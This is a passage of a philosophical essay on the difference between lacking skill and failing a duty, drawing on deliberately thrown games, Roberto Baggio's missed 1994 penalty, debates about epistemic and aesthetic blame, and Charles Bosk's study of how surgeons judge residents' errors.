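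Finally, a doctor tells a healthy patient that he needs an operation, which leaves the same scar whether she was mistaken or lying. If she misread the scan, the patient has reason to doubt her competence and to get a second opinion on whatever else she has told him. If she read it correctly but wanted the fee, she diagnosed him competently and defrauded him.

So the result of the test depends on what we are judging. Learning that a failure was deliberate improves our view of the person's ability, or at least removes an objection to it, but usually worsens our view of their will. We don't have to classify medicine as either a matter of skill or a matter of duty, because we can judge a doctor in both ways for the same false diagnosis.

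### Not trying

This test doesn't catch the surgeon who doesn't care about the knot, because she never intended it to fail. Gary Watson discussed people like her in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) and concluded that "Not trying can be a failure of virtue but not of skill" (quoted in Stichter 2015, *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*). A tennis player who doesn't try hard one day is no less skilled, since skill shows fully only in wholehearted performances. But a half-hearted attempt to save somebody's life does reflect on the rescuer's character.

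Stichter explains why evidence of skill differs from evidence of kindness. A spectator watching someone play a mediocre match can't tell whether she is a competent player doing her best or an expert coasting. She can show that she is an expert by playing brilliantly the next day. Someone who makes a half-hearted attempt at kindness can't show that they are kind in the same way, because even if they make a wholehearted attempt the next day, they were still indifferent the day before.

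Under Watson's principle, the surgeon who didn't care showed a fault of will, because she could have tied the knot properly but didn't try. The surgeon who concentrated did try, so her knot shows at most a lack of ability.

### Are virtues skills after all?

Stichter defends the view that the virtues are moral skills, and he doesn't think cases like these show otherwise. He sets out three cases that seem to count against his view.

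Two of the cases are Watson's half-hearted performer and the chess master who throws a game. The third is a doctor who works hard and heals her patients but does it all for the money. Her motive doesn't count against her medical expertise. But if we learned that all of somebody's kind acts had a selfish motive, we would stop calling that person kind. This is Aristotle's requirement that a virtuous person choose the act for its own sake. Duty doesn't normally require this much, since the doctor's patients have received the care she owed them and have nothing to complain of.

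Robert Roberts has denied that deliberate mistakes separate virtue from skill. In his view, a person who intentionally fails to be patient may act immorally, but because the failure was intentional, it doesn't show that he *lacks* patience. Stichter replies that choosing not to exercise patience when morality calls for it looks like a failure to be patient. That reasoning seems right for kindness but less clearly right for patience. If a father could easily have waited for his son to tie his shoes but snapped at him to impress an impatient friend, he has been unkind, but it isn't obvious that he is an impatient man. Virtues that consist largely of self-control may be more like skills than other virtues are.

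Stichter's own defence starts from psychological research on expertise. By common estimates, becoming an expert takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, of deliberate practice, in which people keep working at specific things they can't yet do. Experts who stop practising get worse. Nobody reaches that level without strong and lasting motivation, so it is misleading to describe expertise as a capacity people could have without caring about using it. But this research is about how people acquire and keep a skill. A pianist who practised for 10,000 hours because she was afraid of her mother may play as well as one who loved the music. Stichter grants that his three cases still need an answer.

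Stichter answers that we should judge the performer as well as the performance. Watson had already pointed out that someone can be good *at* tennis without being a good tennis player overall, since being a good player also takes commitment to the game. A surgeon who operates half-heartedly is a bad doctor even if she can operate superbly. So is a doctor who recommends expensive procedures that her patients don't need, however well she carries them out. A chess master who throws a game is more skilled than a player who tries hard and loses, but less committed to chess. Stichter argues that if we judge performers this way, motivation matters in skills much as it does in virtues.

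This is true of how people talk about doctors and players, but much of the force of the medical examples comes from the risk to patients. If someone plays chess alone against a computer and gives it half his attention, we might say that he isn't a serious chess player. He could reply, like the tennis player in Wittgenstein's example, that he doesn't want to be one, and nobody would resent him. People resent a surgeon's lack of commitment because it could harm the patient.

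Stichter himself accepts one difference between skill and virtue. A skill has an essentially fixed end, such as winning at chess, and a person can be an expert without asking whether that end is worth pursuing. A tennis player who misses her match to help the victims of a car crash has judged well, but her choice doesn't make her a better tennis player. An expert torturer may be entirely committed to torture, though with practical wisdom he would have known not to do it at all.

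Practical wisdom includes much know-how. Stichter borrows an example from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, in which a child is drowning in a fast river. A well-meaning person dives straight in and can't catch up with the child. A practically wise person first runs along the bank to get ahead of the child. The person who dived straight in has fallen short of practical wisdom, but hardly anyone would blame him as they would blame a bystander who didn't help because he didn't care. Even in a rescue, then, a failure of know-how differs from a failure of will.

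### Jenny and Benny

Horst (2023), in *Moral Worth and Skillful Action*, argues that skill resembles virtue but differs from it in what a good performance depends on. He imagines Jenny, a professional chess player who is playing flawlessly at a local tournament only to impress Magnus. If Magnus stopped watching, she would stop paying attention to which moves were right. Horst thinks she still deserves full credit for her chess.

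Benny has lately been doing the morally right thing every time, but only to impress Lucy, who he believes likes that sort of man. If he lost interest in her, or learned that she preferred wicked men, moral considerations would no longer move him. Benny doesn't seem to deserve moral credit for his good behaviour.

Horst argues that a skill is a *conditional* responsiveness to what makes a performance right. Skilled people respond to it only when they have a separate motive to take part, which the skill itself doesn't supply. Virtue is an *unconditional* responsiveness, so it needs no separate motive. This explains Foot's observation about deliberate error, which Horst adopts. A chess player who makes a bad move on purpose has not met the condition for responding as a skilled player would, but the same can't be said of a person who refuses on purpose to help someone in need, because virtue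 has no such condition.

A defender of the skill view might reply that Benny's problem is his ulterior motive, and that moral skill requires doing right for its own sake. Horst answers that plumbers mostly fix leaks to earn a living, and nobody thinks less of their plumbing, so the defender would have to make an exception for morality. The defender could also say that moral skill is unusual in being unconditional, but Horst thinks this gives up the comparison with chess and piano playing that made the view attractive.

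Reliability doesn't explain the difference either. Horst describes a chess player who loves winning more than anything else and therefore always plays the right move when she can see it. Her responsiveness still depends on that love, even though she never loses it. Virtue comes in degrees and can be inconsistent. A mostly selfish person who helps a stranger can deserve credit if the stranger's need was enough to move him.

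Horst's argument is about credit, and withholding credit from Benny isn't the same as blaming him. He has done nothing wrong so far. The two cases differ in blame once Magnus and Lucy go home. If Jenny then starts playing carelessly, her opponent gains an easy point and nobody need have a grievance, but if Benny stops keeping his promises, the people he made them to will have a grievance.

Horst and Stichter may disagree less than it seems. Horst accepts that we also judge athletes by their commitment. His example is the footballer Diego Maradona, who was among the most skilled players ever but was famously erratic in his commitment to the demands of the sport. Horst treats ability and commitment as separate assessments and counts only the first as an assessment of skill, while Stichter counts both. This difference matters for theories of virtue, but on either view Maradona's ability is distinct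 from his commitment.

### The prosecutor who loses on purpose

In *Aristotle and Expertise*, Birondo goes further than Stichter and argues that commitment is part of expertise itself. On this view, the capacity that someone still has when they use it half-heartedly is only "anemic" skill. A surgeon who makes shoddy attempts at routine life-saving operations and says "I could do it if I really wanted to" sounds to Birondo like a man who insists that he could be faithful to his wife if he really wanted to.

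Birondo thinks Aristotle should have agreed. Aristotle held that a good lyre player is one who plays the lyre well, just as a good human being is one who lives well. If so, someone who keeps performing badly by choice is not a good performer. Birondo suggests that Aristotle missed this partly because he lived in a slave economy and looked down on people who worked for a living. People in such a society could easily look at what craftsmen produced and overlook the spirit in which they worked.

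The best case for Birondo's view is a prosecutor who breaks the rules of procedure, causes a mistrial and lets a war criminal go free. Birondo thinks that learning she did it on purpose would not restore anyone's confidence in her expertise. If that is right, the test gives the wrong result for a skill.

But "confidence in her expertise" can mean confidence that she knows the rules or confidence that she will try to win. Any doubt her employers had about whether she knew the rules is now gone, but they can no longer rely on her to try to win. If she had broken the rules through ignorance, they might have sent her on a course. Because she already knows the rules, a course wouldn't help, and they would dismiss her.

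Birondo tells a basketball story that shows the difference between ability and commitment, though without vouching for the exact figures. Before the last game of a season, a coach told Samuel Dalembert that his contract promised a $50,000 bonus if he reached a certain number of rebounds. He needed 18 and had been averaging 8.6 a game. He had all 18 by half-time. Birondo counts the motive against Dalembert's expertise as a player. But anyone watching would surely have raised their estimate of his ability and begun to wonder how hard he had tried in earlier games.

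Birondo doesn't claim that this richer kind of expertise is morally good, since hitmen for drug cartels could have it. He also accepts that there is still a gap between expertise and virtue, because people can give up being physicians or musicians but can't, without drastic measures, give up being human.

### What survives

The test holds up well for skill in the sense of a learned ability. None of these writers thinks that throwing a game makes a chess master less able to play. Stichter and Birondo add that people also judge performers by their commitment, and that a deliberate failure worsens that judgment, as it does for a liar. The test therefore separates judgments of ability from judgments of commitment, but it does not separate two kinds of activity.

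Criticizing someone's commitment isn't always moral criticism. Horst mentions a pianist who plays a piece at the wrong speed for comic effect, and a car mechanic who refuses to repair a client's car because the client hasn't paid for the last job. Both deliberately fall short of what they could do, but neither has necessarily wronged anyone. Intending a bad result makes a person look worse only if they had some reason to avoid it, and we can't use the test to work out which standards carry a duty.

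The test also doesn't show that an unintended failure is innocent. Suppose the doctor gave her false diagnosis because she was hungry and looked at only half of the scan. Doing it on purpose would have been worse, but she is still blameworthy. Watson's point about not trying applies to her, as it does to the surgeon who didn't care. The case of a person who forgets a promise is less clear, because forgetting isn't a choice, but it also doesn't show that they were unable to keep the promise.

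If the knot tied by the surgeon who concentrated is evidence only of what she can do, the explanation predicts that nobody should resent her for it, no matter how much was at stake or how many people were relying on her.

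## The missed penalty and blame for poor performance

On 17 July 1994, Italy played Brazil in the final of the football World Cup in Pasadena, California. Millions of people were relying on Roberto Baggio, who had scored five of Italy's six goals in the knockout rounds. The match was goalless after 120 minutes, so it went to penalties. Baggio sent Italy's last one over the bar, and Brazil won. Fans around the world blamed him. The news agency ANSA (2019) reported that he was still losing sleep over the miss 25 years later.

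Fans blamed Baggio for missing the penalty, but if a mistake wrongs nobody, they had no complaint against him. People often blame bad athletes, artists and reasoners in the same way. Matheson and Milam use Baggio's miss to introduce this problem in *The Case against Non-Moral Blame*. They conclude that nobody should ever blame anyone for a failure that isn't also a moral failure.

In their view, the fans could still complain, because people can judge that a performance was bad, feel displeased about it and say so without blaming anyone. To blame someone is also to demand that they had acted differently, and blame is partly meant to sting. Someone who dislikes an album by the metal band Rotting Christ has a reason to skip the concert, but isn't demanding that the band had never made the album.

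### Moral blame in disguise

Matheson and Milam first argue that much blame for poor performance is really moral blame. A fan asked to defend his anger at Baggio may say that Baggio earned a huge salary, should have practised more, or took the kick as if he didn't care, rather than insist that a bad shot is enough to justify it.

They also try removing the moral features from a case. You buy badly made shoes from Dave, get blisters on a walking tour of New Orleans, and ring his shop to shout at him. The anger seems reasonable. Now suppose you had no plans for the blisters to ruin, and then suppose the shoes don't hurt at all. Dave has still sold you a bad pair, so finally suppose he sends two pairs, only one of them shoddy, and lets you return the one you like less. The shoddy pair is as badly made as before, but there no longer seems to be anything to be angry about.

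In another pair of cases, a NASA scientist carelessly makes an easily avoidable error while tracking an asteroid, and the Earth escapes catastrophe only by chance. A student makes the same careless error in a physics exam. The student should lose marks, but only the scientist seems to deserve blame.

Piovarchy (2025), in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, is unconvinced, arguing that "Because he missed the shot!" is a perfectly good answer when someone asks why a fan is blaming a player. A fan who brings up salaries may only be struggling to answer the harder question of why people should blame poor performers at all.

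Piovarchy also thinks that removing the moral features proves little. He imagines philosophers who believe that only failures such as bad reasoning and ugliness deserve blame. If you told them about a murder, they would say murderers reason hastily and corpses are ugly, and ask for a case of wrongdoing with no such features. He suspects that few such cases exist, and that these philosophers could always report feeling no urge to blame anyone in them.

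Nearly everyone would blame a poisoner who plans for months and leaves a peaceful-looking body, even though he has reasoned carefully and made nothing ugly. Hardly anyone would blame Dave for the spare pair of shoes. This is some evidence that the anger at Dave was reasonable because of the moral features.

Piovarchy has a better point about the asteroid. Killing is worse than stealing, but that doesn't make stealing innocent. Likewise, the fact that the NASA scientist is more blameworthy doesn't show that the student is blameless. That she deserves no blame at all is a separate judgment. It seems right, although her parents might blame her if they were paying for the course.

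### Whether the blame was fair

A fan could still say that it was an atrocious shot and that he holds nothing else against Baggio. Matheson and Milam reply that blame can do harm, so people should blame someone only if they have good evidence that the person is at fault, care about the standard themselves, don't single people out or overdo it, and have some prospect of doing good. Blame for poor performance often does not meet these conditions. For example, a friend whom everyone blames for careless moves in a board game may stop playing.

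Much of the blame put on Baggio fails them too. Gates points out in *On This Day at the World Cup* that two other Italians, Franco Baresi and Daniele Massaro, had missed before him. According to FourFourTwo's magazine profile *World Cup icons*, Baggio often adds that Brazil could still have won with their last kick if he had scored. In his autobiography he complained that people wanted a single picture to represent the finals and chose his miss. Blame of footballers can also be grossly out of proportion. After Andrés Escobar of Colombia scored an own goal at the same tournament, a gunman murdered him.

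These are good reasons not to blame Baggio, but they don't distinguish skill from duty. As Piovarchy notes, moral blame often fails the same conditions, and nobody concludes that moral blame is never justified. People blame liars hypocritically, too harshly or to no effect. Kubala (2023), in *Aesthetic Blame*, adds that a rule against ineffective blame would seem to forbid blaming the dead.

The unfairness of singling Baggio out was not the main problem either, because the fans would hardly have improved matters by blaming Baresi and Massaro just as much.

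### What Baggio owed the fans

It seems, then, that Baggio was never a proper target for blame. Matheson and Milam's final argument would explain why. They hold that people deserve blame only for failing to meet an obligation, and that nobody is obligated to meet a standard of skill as such. It would have been good if Baggio had scored, but he could have skipped the tournament or retired from football without deserving blame.

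One reply is that the player chose to play. The philosopher Dana Nelkin has suggested that people become subject to standards like these by choosing to take part in an activity. That might explain why a miss in a final seems worse than a miss in training, where players are supposed to experiment.

Matheson and Milam consider a game called Slap-in-the-face Scrabble, in which anyone who fails to play the highest-scoring word available gets slapped. The players have consented to the slap, which is a penalty within the game and doesn't amount to blame. Judges who mark down an ice skater for touching the ice with her hand may feel sorry for her and still admire her. Matheson and Milam argue that if opting in did create an obligation, it would do so through an agreement, and breaking an agreement is a moral failure.

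But a penalty taker can hardly have agreed to score, because no player can guarantee a goal, and everyone who follows football knows that good players miss penalties. At most, the player agrees to prepare properly and to try. The friend who promised a lift from hospital, by contrast, promised more than an attempt. Baggio owed the fans an honest attempt, and as far as anyone knows he made one.

Matheson and Milam's position is a little too convenient. Whenever blame seems right, they find a moral failure behind it, and when they can't find one, they say blame is out of place. They admit that their view would require people to change how they behave. Still, they seem to be right that missing a penalty doesn't by itself justify blame.

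### What blame adds to being told that one sang flat

Hieronymi (2004) observes in *The Force and Fairness of Blame* that moral blame is a more serious criticism than being told that one's singing was flat, one's cooking bland or one's conversation dull, though someone who has sung badly in public may doubt this. She then asks where the extra force of blame comes from.

Some of the force of blame comes from what blamers do, such as shunning or punishing people, but people can blame someone without doing anything. The force might instead come from the blamer's feelings. Hieronymi doubts this, because being the object of someone's unpleasant emotion doesn't seem weighty enough to explain it. Others have suggested that blame goes deeper than other criticism because it judges a person's will. Yet people also exercise their will when they choose a chess move or plan a meal, and criticism of their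 chess or cooking doesn't have the force of blame.

Hieronymi argues that much of blame's force comes from what the blamer believes. To blame someone is largely to judge that they showed ill will or too little regard for somebody. People care about having relationships in which each side regards the other properly and both sides know it. If a friend concludes that you have shown her disregard, you no longer have that kind of relationship with her, even if she is mistaken. A plain statement of fact can have force because the fact matters so much to the people involved.

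She adds that blame calls for a further response. If someone criticizes a chess move, the player has to defend it or admit the error and avoid repeating it. A person who has wronged a friend must do the same and also repair the relationship, perhaps by apologizing.

Hieronymi's account also limits what Matheson and Milam can conclude from the harm blame does. She argues that the force of a judgment cannot make it unfair. People judge by asking whether something is true, and the pain the answer would cause has no bearing on that. The pain can only be a reason to keep quiet or to avoid thinking about the question. The harm was therefore a reason not to boo Baggio, but a fan who thought he had let Italy down through indifference was wrong because Baggio wasn't indifferent, not because the blame was harmful.

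Athletes do apologize for missing, though, and Piovarchy points out that they apologize for the miss itself and not for a moral offence. This may not show much, since people also say they are sorry about a death they had nothing to do with. We can tell the two kinds of apology apart by imagining that the player never apologized. If Baggio had walked off without a word, it would have been odd for a teammate to complain years later that he had never said sorry for missing. The complaint would not have been odd if Baggio had missed because he was out drinking the night before.

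His sleepless nights are harder to interpret. Portmore (2019), in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, includes poor athletic performance among the things for which people blame themselves. Matheson and Milam reply that nobody has shown self-blame helps a player more than plain dissatisfaction with how he played. At a camp for young footballers in 2019, Baggio spoke about the miss and said such situations can serve as lessons. That sounds more like regret than guilt, and regret can also cause sleepless nights.

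### Blaming people for what they believe

Beliefs are a harder case than penalties, because people depend every day on what others believe. Philosophers disagree about whether epistemic blame exists, that is, blame for believing or reasoning badly, apart from any moral failure. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, gives a typical example. Stephen tells his colleague Amari over lunch that he consults a fortune-teller before buying shares. Amari tells him this is a terribly unreliable method, but he is unmoved, and she decides not to trust his financial advice in future.

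The philosopher Cameron Boult would say that Amari is blaming Stephen, even if she isn't angry. In *Epistemic Blame as Relationship Modification* (Boult, 2024), he defends an account adapted from T. M. Scanlon's theory of moral blame. In Boult's view, people who rely on each other for information have an epistemic relationship, which consists of their intentions, expectations and attitudes towards each other as thinkers. Someone deserves epistemic blame if they damage this relationship by falling short of its standards, for instance through dogmatism or wishful thinking. To blame them is to change one's own side of the relationship in response, usually by trusting them less on the topic. This would make blame more than a negative evaluation without requiring resentment, which seems out of place towards a bad reasoner.

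Tim Smartt objected that ordinary evaluation already does this. If Amari calls Stephen's belief irrational, she warns others not to rely on him and puts some pressure on him to do better, so it isn't clear what blame would add.

Smartt also points out that it often makes sense to trust people less even when they are not at fault. A four-year-old, someone who grew up in a cult and someone whose morning coffee contained a drug may all believe absurd things. We should be wary of what they tell us, but we shouldn't blame them. Smartt doubts that people feel much about bad reasoning as such. It is hard, for example, to be upset with the philosopher David Lewis for once believing that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

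Boult replies that judging that someone has reasoned badly is different from being bothered by it. A person might be pleased to notice a rival's blunder. He adds that reduced trust counts as blame only when it reflects a judgment that the person fell short of what others could legitimately expect. Nobody can legitimately expect people to avoid errors they have a good excuse for, so trusting the drugged colleague less is merely prudent.

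Piovarchy believes in epistemic blame but thinks this reply fails. In *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification*, he argues that if our expectations already allow for excuses, the drugged colleague hasn't violated any of them. Boult then can't distinguish him from a colleague whose beliefs are justified. Boult also needs a separate theory of who has an excuse, and that theory would leave little for the relationship to explain.

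Piovarchy traces the problem to a difference between Boult and Scanlon. The ideal of Scanlon's moral relationship is mutual concern, while that of Boult's epistemic relationship is reliability. A theft reveals how little the thief cares about the owner's interests, but a careless belief about share prices usually reveals only what the believer thinks about share prices. Most people who reason badly are trying to get things right and think they are succeeding. So the four-year-old deserves epistemic blame if it is a response to unreliability, but hardly anyone deserves it if it is a response to bad attitudes towards other people.

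In defending epistemic blame, Piovarchy accepts that evaluation already puts some pressure on bad reasoners. But telling a wrongdoer that he acted wrongly also puts pressure on him, and nobody infers that moral blame is redundant. We can also sensibly say that someone is too irrational to rely on but that we don't blame him for it. Piovarchy thinks that blame upholds norms that matter to a community, first by putting pressure on people from outside, until over time they follow the norms without it. Moral and epistemic norms have real authority because communities need their members to treat one another well and to be reliable sources of information. Rules about office furniture lack that authority, so there is no kind of blame specific to them. He suggests that people are unsure about blame in sport and art because they are unsure whether the norms there have this authority.

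This seems a better defence than Boult's, but Matheson and Milam could accept much of it. If careless believers deserve blame because other people depend on them for information, their carelessness looks like a failure to do their share, which is a moral failure. Suppose Stephen lived alone on an island and read tea leaves to decide where to fish. His method would be just as bad, but it is hard to see why anyone should blame him.

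Piovarchy also excuses people who lacked the capacity to believe the right thing, so on his view people deserve blame for failing to use an ability they have. This rule would be too harsh in sport. Baggio had the ability to score, as does every expert who misses. If having the ability were enough to make a miss blameworthy, experts would deserve blame for misses we forgive in beginners.

Heil has a simpler explanation of what Amari is doing. The authorities can take away the driving licence of someone whose illness makes them dangerous at the wheel. This is unpleasant for the driver, but its purpose is to prevent accidents, and it doesn't imply that the driver is at fault. An illegal street racer may lose his licence and also pay a fine, and only the fine is a punishment. Heil argues that trusting someone less is like taking away a licence, because it protects other people from bad information.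 It can be appropriate both for Stephen, who is at fault, and for a senile mother who isn't at fault for sending money to a supposed Nigerian prince. Trusting someone less makes sense only while they are likely to make further errors.

In sport, too, a manager can give the next penalty to somebody else to protect the team's chances without thinking that Baggio did anything wrong. The change may be unjustified, since one miss is weak evidence against an expert, but the manager would then be misjudging Baggio's ability, not accusing him unfairly.

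### The violinist's pauses

Kubala defends blame for bad art with a case designed to exclude any moral failure. A professional violinist puts halting, jerky pauses into the main theme of the third movement of Brahms's Violin Concerto. He has practised, he plays every note in the score, and he sincerely believes this is a good way to play the theme. A listener who used to admire him is frustrated, decides to avoid his concerts and warns others about them. Kubala treats blame as a form of protest, and he thinks the listener is right to protest because the violinist has distorted a valuable work.

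Kubala doesn't extend this to wrong notes. He accepts that even experts blamelessly make small mistakes all the time, and he stresses that the violinist chose the pauses knowingly. The pianist who played F natural instead of F sharp would therefore not be blameworthy.

But the violinist didn't choose to play *badly*. Like the teacher who thought "recieve" was correct, he did what he meant to do and was wrong about the standard. When the listener avoids his concerts, she is doing much what Amari did with Stephen's financial advice, and when she tells people that the pauses spoil the piece, she is criticizing his performance. It is less clear that she could demand an apology. Kubala mentions that the tenor Luciano Pavarotti apologized after singing a Verdi aria poorly at the La Scala opera house in Milan, and said that the audience had been right to criticize him. He admitted that he sang badly,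 but not necessarily that he had wronged anyone.

### A difference of kind or of degree

Being booed at La Scala probably hurts a singer more than being mildly reproached for forgetting to post a letter. If blame were simply harsher criticism, the booing would be a better example of blame than the reproach. Criticism of skill and blame overlap in how much they hurt, and any difference there is one of degree.

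Criticism of a poor performance and blame for a wrong require different kinds of answer. A player who misses a penalty can answer criticism of his penalty-taking by scoring the next fifty, and harsher criticism wouldn't give him anything to apologize for. A friend who broke a promise so as to stay in and watch television would still owe an apology for that evening, even after keeping every promise for the next fifty years.

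Some philosophers emphasize what blame for poor performance and moral blame have in common. Björnsson (2022), in *Due Regard*, holds that blame "has its home in domains of skill", and Piovarchy treats moral and epistemic blame as two uses of one practice. They may be right about where blame comes from. A piano teacher notices faults, gets annoyed and presses the pupil to do better, and people who blame each other for lying do the same. But once the pupil plays the passage correctly, she has done everything the teacher can ask, whereas a liar who starts telling the truth must still answer for the old lie.

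So the third explanation seems right about Baggio, who owed the fans an honest attempt and made one. It is less obviously right about the surgeon who concentrated on a knot that slipped anyway. She too may have owed only her best attempt, but her patient trusted her with his life, and he is bleeding because the knot slipped. If he resents her, it will be harder to persuade him that she has done him no wrong.

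## How surgeons forgive technical errors and punish breaches of duty

The surgeon's colleagues must also judge her slipped knot. If she is still in training, they have a reason to be lenient, though it will mean little to the bleeding patient. Learners need room to make mistakes, and she will tie some of her early bad knots in patients however long she practises on foam pads.

If that is why mistakes escape blame, we would expect people who teach a dangerous skill to forgive their pupils' errors of skill and stay strict about duty. In the early 1970s Charles Bosk, a sociology graduate student at the University of Chicago, spent 18 months in a surgical training programme studying how attendings, the senior surgeons in charge, dealt with errors by residents, the qualified doctors they were training. He published the results in 1979 as *Forgive and Remember*. The surgeon Pauline Chen writes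 in the Virginia Quarterly Review that Bosk joined ward rounds, attended conferences and went into the operating room until he was in effect a member of the team.

### Four kinds of error

Bosk divided the errors into four kinds. In a technical error, a surgeon is conscientious but "his skills fall short of what the task requires". Peter Attia quotes this definition in *Normative errors and Surgisphere* and recalls that as a surgical resident he accidentally cut a patient's bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut.

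In a judgmental error, the surgeon chooses the wrong strategy, such as operating on a patient too frail to survive surgery or waiting when the patient needs an operation. A surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery says this logic is convoluted, because surgeons tend to call a strategy wrong when the patient has done badly. Other doctors do this too. *Mistakes, Medical*, an encyclopedia article by Joel Frader and Bosk, describes studies in which doctors read cases that were identical except for the outcome. The doctors found more fault with the treatment when the patient did badly, even when the researchers told them to ignore the outcome.

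Frader and Bosk write that attendings expected both kinds of error as a normal consequence of letting inexperienced residents operate. They forgave these errors as long as the resident didn't repeat them, especially within a single rotation (a period of work under one team). Most such errors counted as the attending's responsibility, so a resident's career could survive them.

Surgeons discussed deaths and complications at a regular meeting, the morbidity and mortality conference. Chen had to present a case there in her second year as a resident. A patient recovering from cancer surgery had worked one hand free and pulled out his breathing tube, and she had failed to revive him. A senior resident told her she should have tried for longer than 45 minutes. Before the conference she dreamed, so vividly that she began to doubt her memory, that she had loosened the patient's restraints herself.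 After a long interrogation, the department chief blamed the temporary intensive-care room, where nobody could have watched the patient properly. Colleagues slapped her on the back as they left.

A normative error is a failure to carry out the duties of the role conscientiously. The Association for Academic Surgery's examples include a resident who sleeps through a pager and one who doesn't tell a senior colleague that something has happened to a patient. Attendings often dismissed residents for such errors. Frader and Bosk think the dismissals deterred other residents, reinforced the group's norms and bound its members together, much as the sociologist Émile Durkheim said punishment does.

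A quasi-normative error breaks one attending's personal rule. The same surgeon remembers that he had to find out who was on call before putting a tube into a patient's chest. One attending wanted the tube held by a silk stitch with the ends wrapped round it and taped down, while another wanted a plain stitch in a synthetic thread, under a Vaseline dressing. Each checked in clinic, and neither would accept the other's method. Bosk found that attendings treated breaches of such personal rules as seriously as breaches of universal ones, and residents could lose their places for either.

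### Why surgeons do not forgive concealment

Attia says surgeons forgive a technical error if the surgeon who made it admits it immediately, takes full responsibility, and does not keep making it.

The first condition protects the patient, because colleagues can't repair a cut bile duct they don't know about. It also protects the resident's training, because an attending can tolerate errors only if residents report them. An attending can infer little about a resident's skill from one cut duct, just as we can infer little about an archer's from one miss, so the attending can reasonably wait and see. But waiting is useless if the resident hides the cut, because the attending will no longer find out about the next one.

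The second condition is partly about ability, since five cut ducts are much stronger evidence of poor skill than one. It is also about effort, since a resident who repeats an error after a colleague has explained it may not have been listening.

Attia's example of a normative error is a doctor who gives penicillin without asking about allergies. When the patient has a reaction, the doctor claims that he did ask and that the patient said no. Failing to ask could have been an oversight by a tired man, but the lie was deliberate, and it shifted the blame to the person he had hurt. Attia would expel such people from medicine because he thinks they go on to do worse. As evidence, he cites the founder of Surgisphere, the company whose data was used in two retracted Covid-19 papers. Former colleagues accused the founder of a long history of dishonesty. But one career that ended in scandal doesn't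 show how many doctors lie once as residents and never do it again.

The fourth explanation fits the evidence so far, but leniency toward beginners can't explain why surgeons also forgive technical errors in people who finished training decades ago. Bosk found that surgeons expected such errors "to happen to everyone", because surgery is at best an imperfectly applied science. The sociologist Eliot Freidson studied a group of fully trained physicians and found that they did little about a colleague's poor work beyond giving him a "talking to" and, if that failed, quietly sending him no more patients.

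Residents also have to learn their duties. A new resident may not know how ill a patient must be to justify waking the attending at three in the morning, and may learn this by getting it wrong. If the need to learn were enough to excuse an error, it would excuse this one too. According to Frader and Bosk, attendings blamed residents when it became hard to believe the residents had acted in good faith. Because this is a judgment about the resident's will, the surgeons seem to have relied at least as much on the second explanation as on the fourth.

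The fourth explanation also leaves out the patient. Berlinger (2011), in *Resolving Harmful Medical Mistakes*, compares the conference to a religious ritual in which the surgeon confesses and a senior surgeon forgives. The injured patient isn't present. She points out that "forgive" can mean to reconcile with someone or to cancel a debt, as when a library forgives late fees. A department can cancel what a resident owes it, but it can't forgive anyone on a patient's behalf. An attending's leniency therefore doesn't prove that the patient has no grounds for complaint.

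Leniency can also keep people from reporting errors. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, one participant described a procedure that a trainee had done incorrectly. Nobody reported it, because "he is learning" and would do better next time. The participant thought the procedure hadn't harmed the patient but wasn't sure it had helped.

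### One surgeon's rules

Severe punishment is not a reliable sign that a resident has breached a duty, because what gets punished can depend on which attending is on call. A resident may be punished severely under one attending for not securing a chest tube with silk, and under others for using it.

In their defence, attendings answer for the patient, so a resident has some obligation to follow even their arbitrary instructions. Some of the rules also have practical reasons behind them. The surgeon with the chest-tube story dislikes Monocryl, a thread for closing skin, because a buried knot can work its way out and bother the patient. If a resident reports using Monocryl, the surgeon concludes that the resident either wasn't paying attention or doesn't know the surgeon's preferences. Only inattention is a failure of conscientiousness, and the surgeon can't tell from the thread which it was.

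The rule about silk resembles the rule about ladies in the smoking room. It applied to residents whatever they thought of it, and they could drop it as soon as they qualified. Breaking it was so serious because the attending, unlike the club secretary, could end a resident's career.

Such power can stop people from doing their real duty. Bosk (2006), in *Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?*, discusses the case of a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia. A surgeon was placing a device for delivering drugs into a vein when the X-ray technician and the anaesthetist both noticed that the guidewire seemed to have entered the boy's heart. Both obeyed the surgeon's own rule of keeping quiet, because the surgeon was known for berating people who gave unsolicited advice on "his case". More than 200 cc of bloody fluid had collected around the heart before somebody drained it. The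 boy recovered but needed a second operation, and his chemotherapy was delayed.

Bosk had once shadowed a surgeon much like this one, immaculately dressed and tyrannical towards residents and nurses. Bosk noted that the man's colleagues got the same results while treating people with respect. He wrote that surgeons told stories celebrating individual responsibility when he did his fieldwork, and that he now thought they needed stories about teams.

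Bosk had already expressed doubts about his own book in the preface to its second edition (2003), titled "A Sociologist Puts on the Hair Shirt". *Book of the Week* (McManus, 2008), a review of a later book by Bosk, describes the most striking of these doubts. The first edition described at length how the faculty dealt with a failing resident called Jones. They thought Jones was technically inept and communicated badly, and even suspected a physical or psychiatric illness. In 2003 Bosk revealed that Jones was a woman, the only female surgeon in a hostile, mostly male department. He called his earlier disguise "deliberately misleading". He also worried that he had missed the importance of her gender in 1979 because ethnographers share the everyday values of the people they study.

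Jones may still have been a poor surgeon. But attendings had to decide whether a resident was acting in good faith, and people are likely to see good faith more readily in those who resemble them.

According to Penn Today's *Medical Students in Surgical Residencies Most Stressed*, Bosk also wrote in the new preface that abusive physical demands on residents were still common. Such demands affect who is to blame when a resident sleeps through a pager. She neglected her patients if she went to bed without switching it on, but if she had been awake for thirty hours, the department that set her schedule is at least as much to blame.

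### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, estimated that medical error killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It attributed most of the errors to faulty systems rather than to individuals. It used the British psychologist James Reason's distinction between failing to carry out a plan as intended and carrying out the wrong plan.

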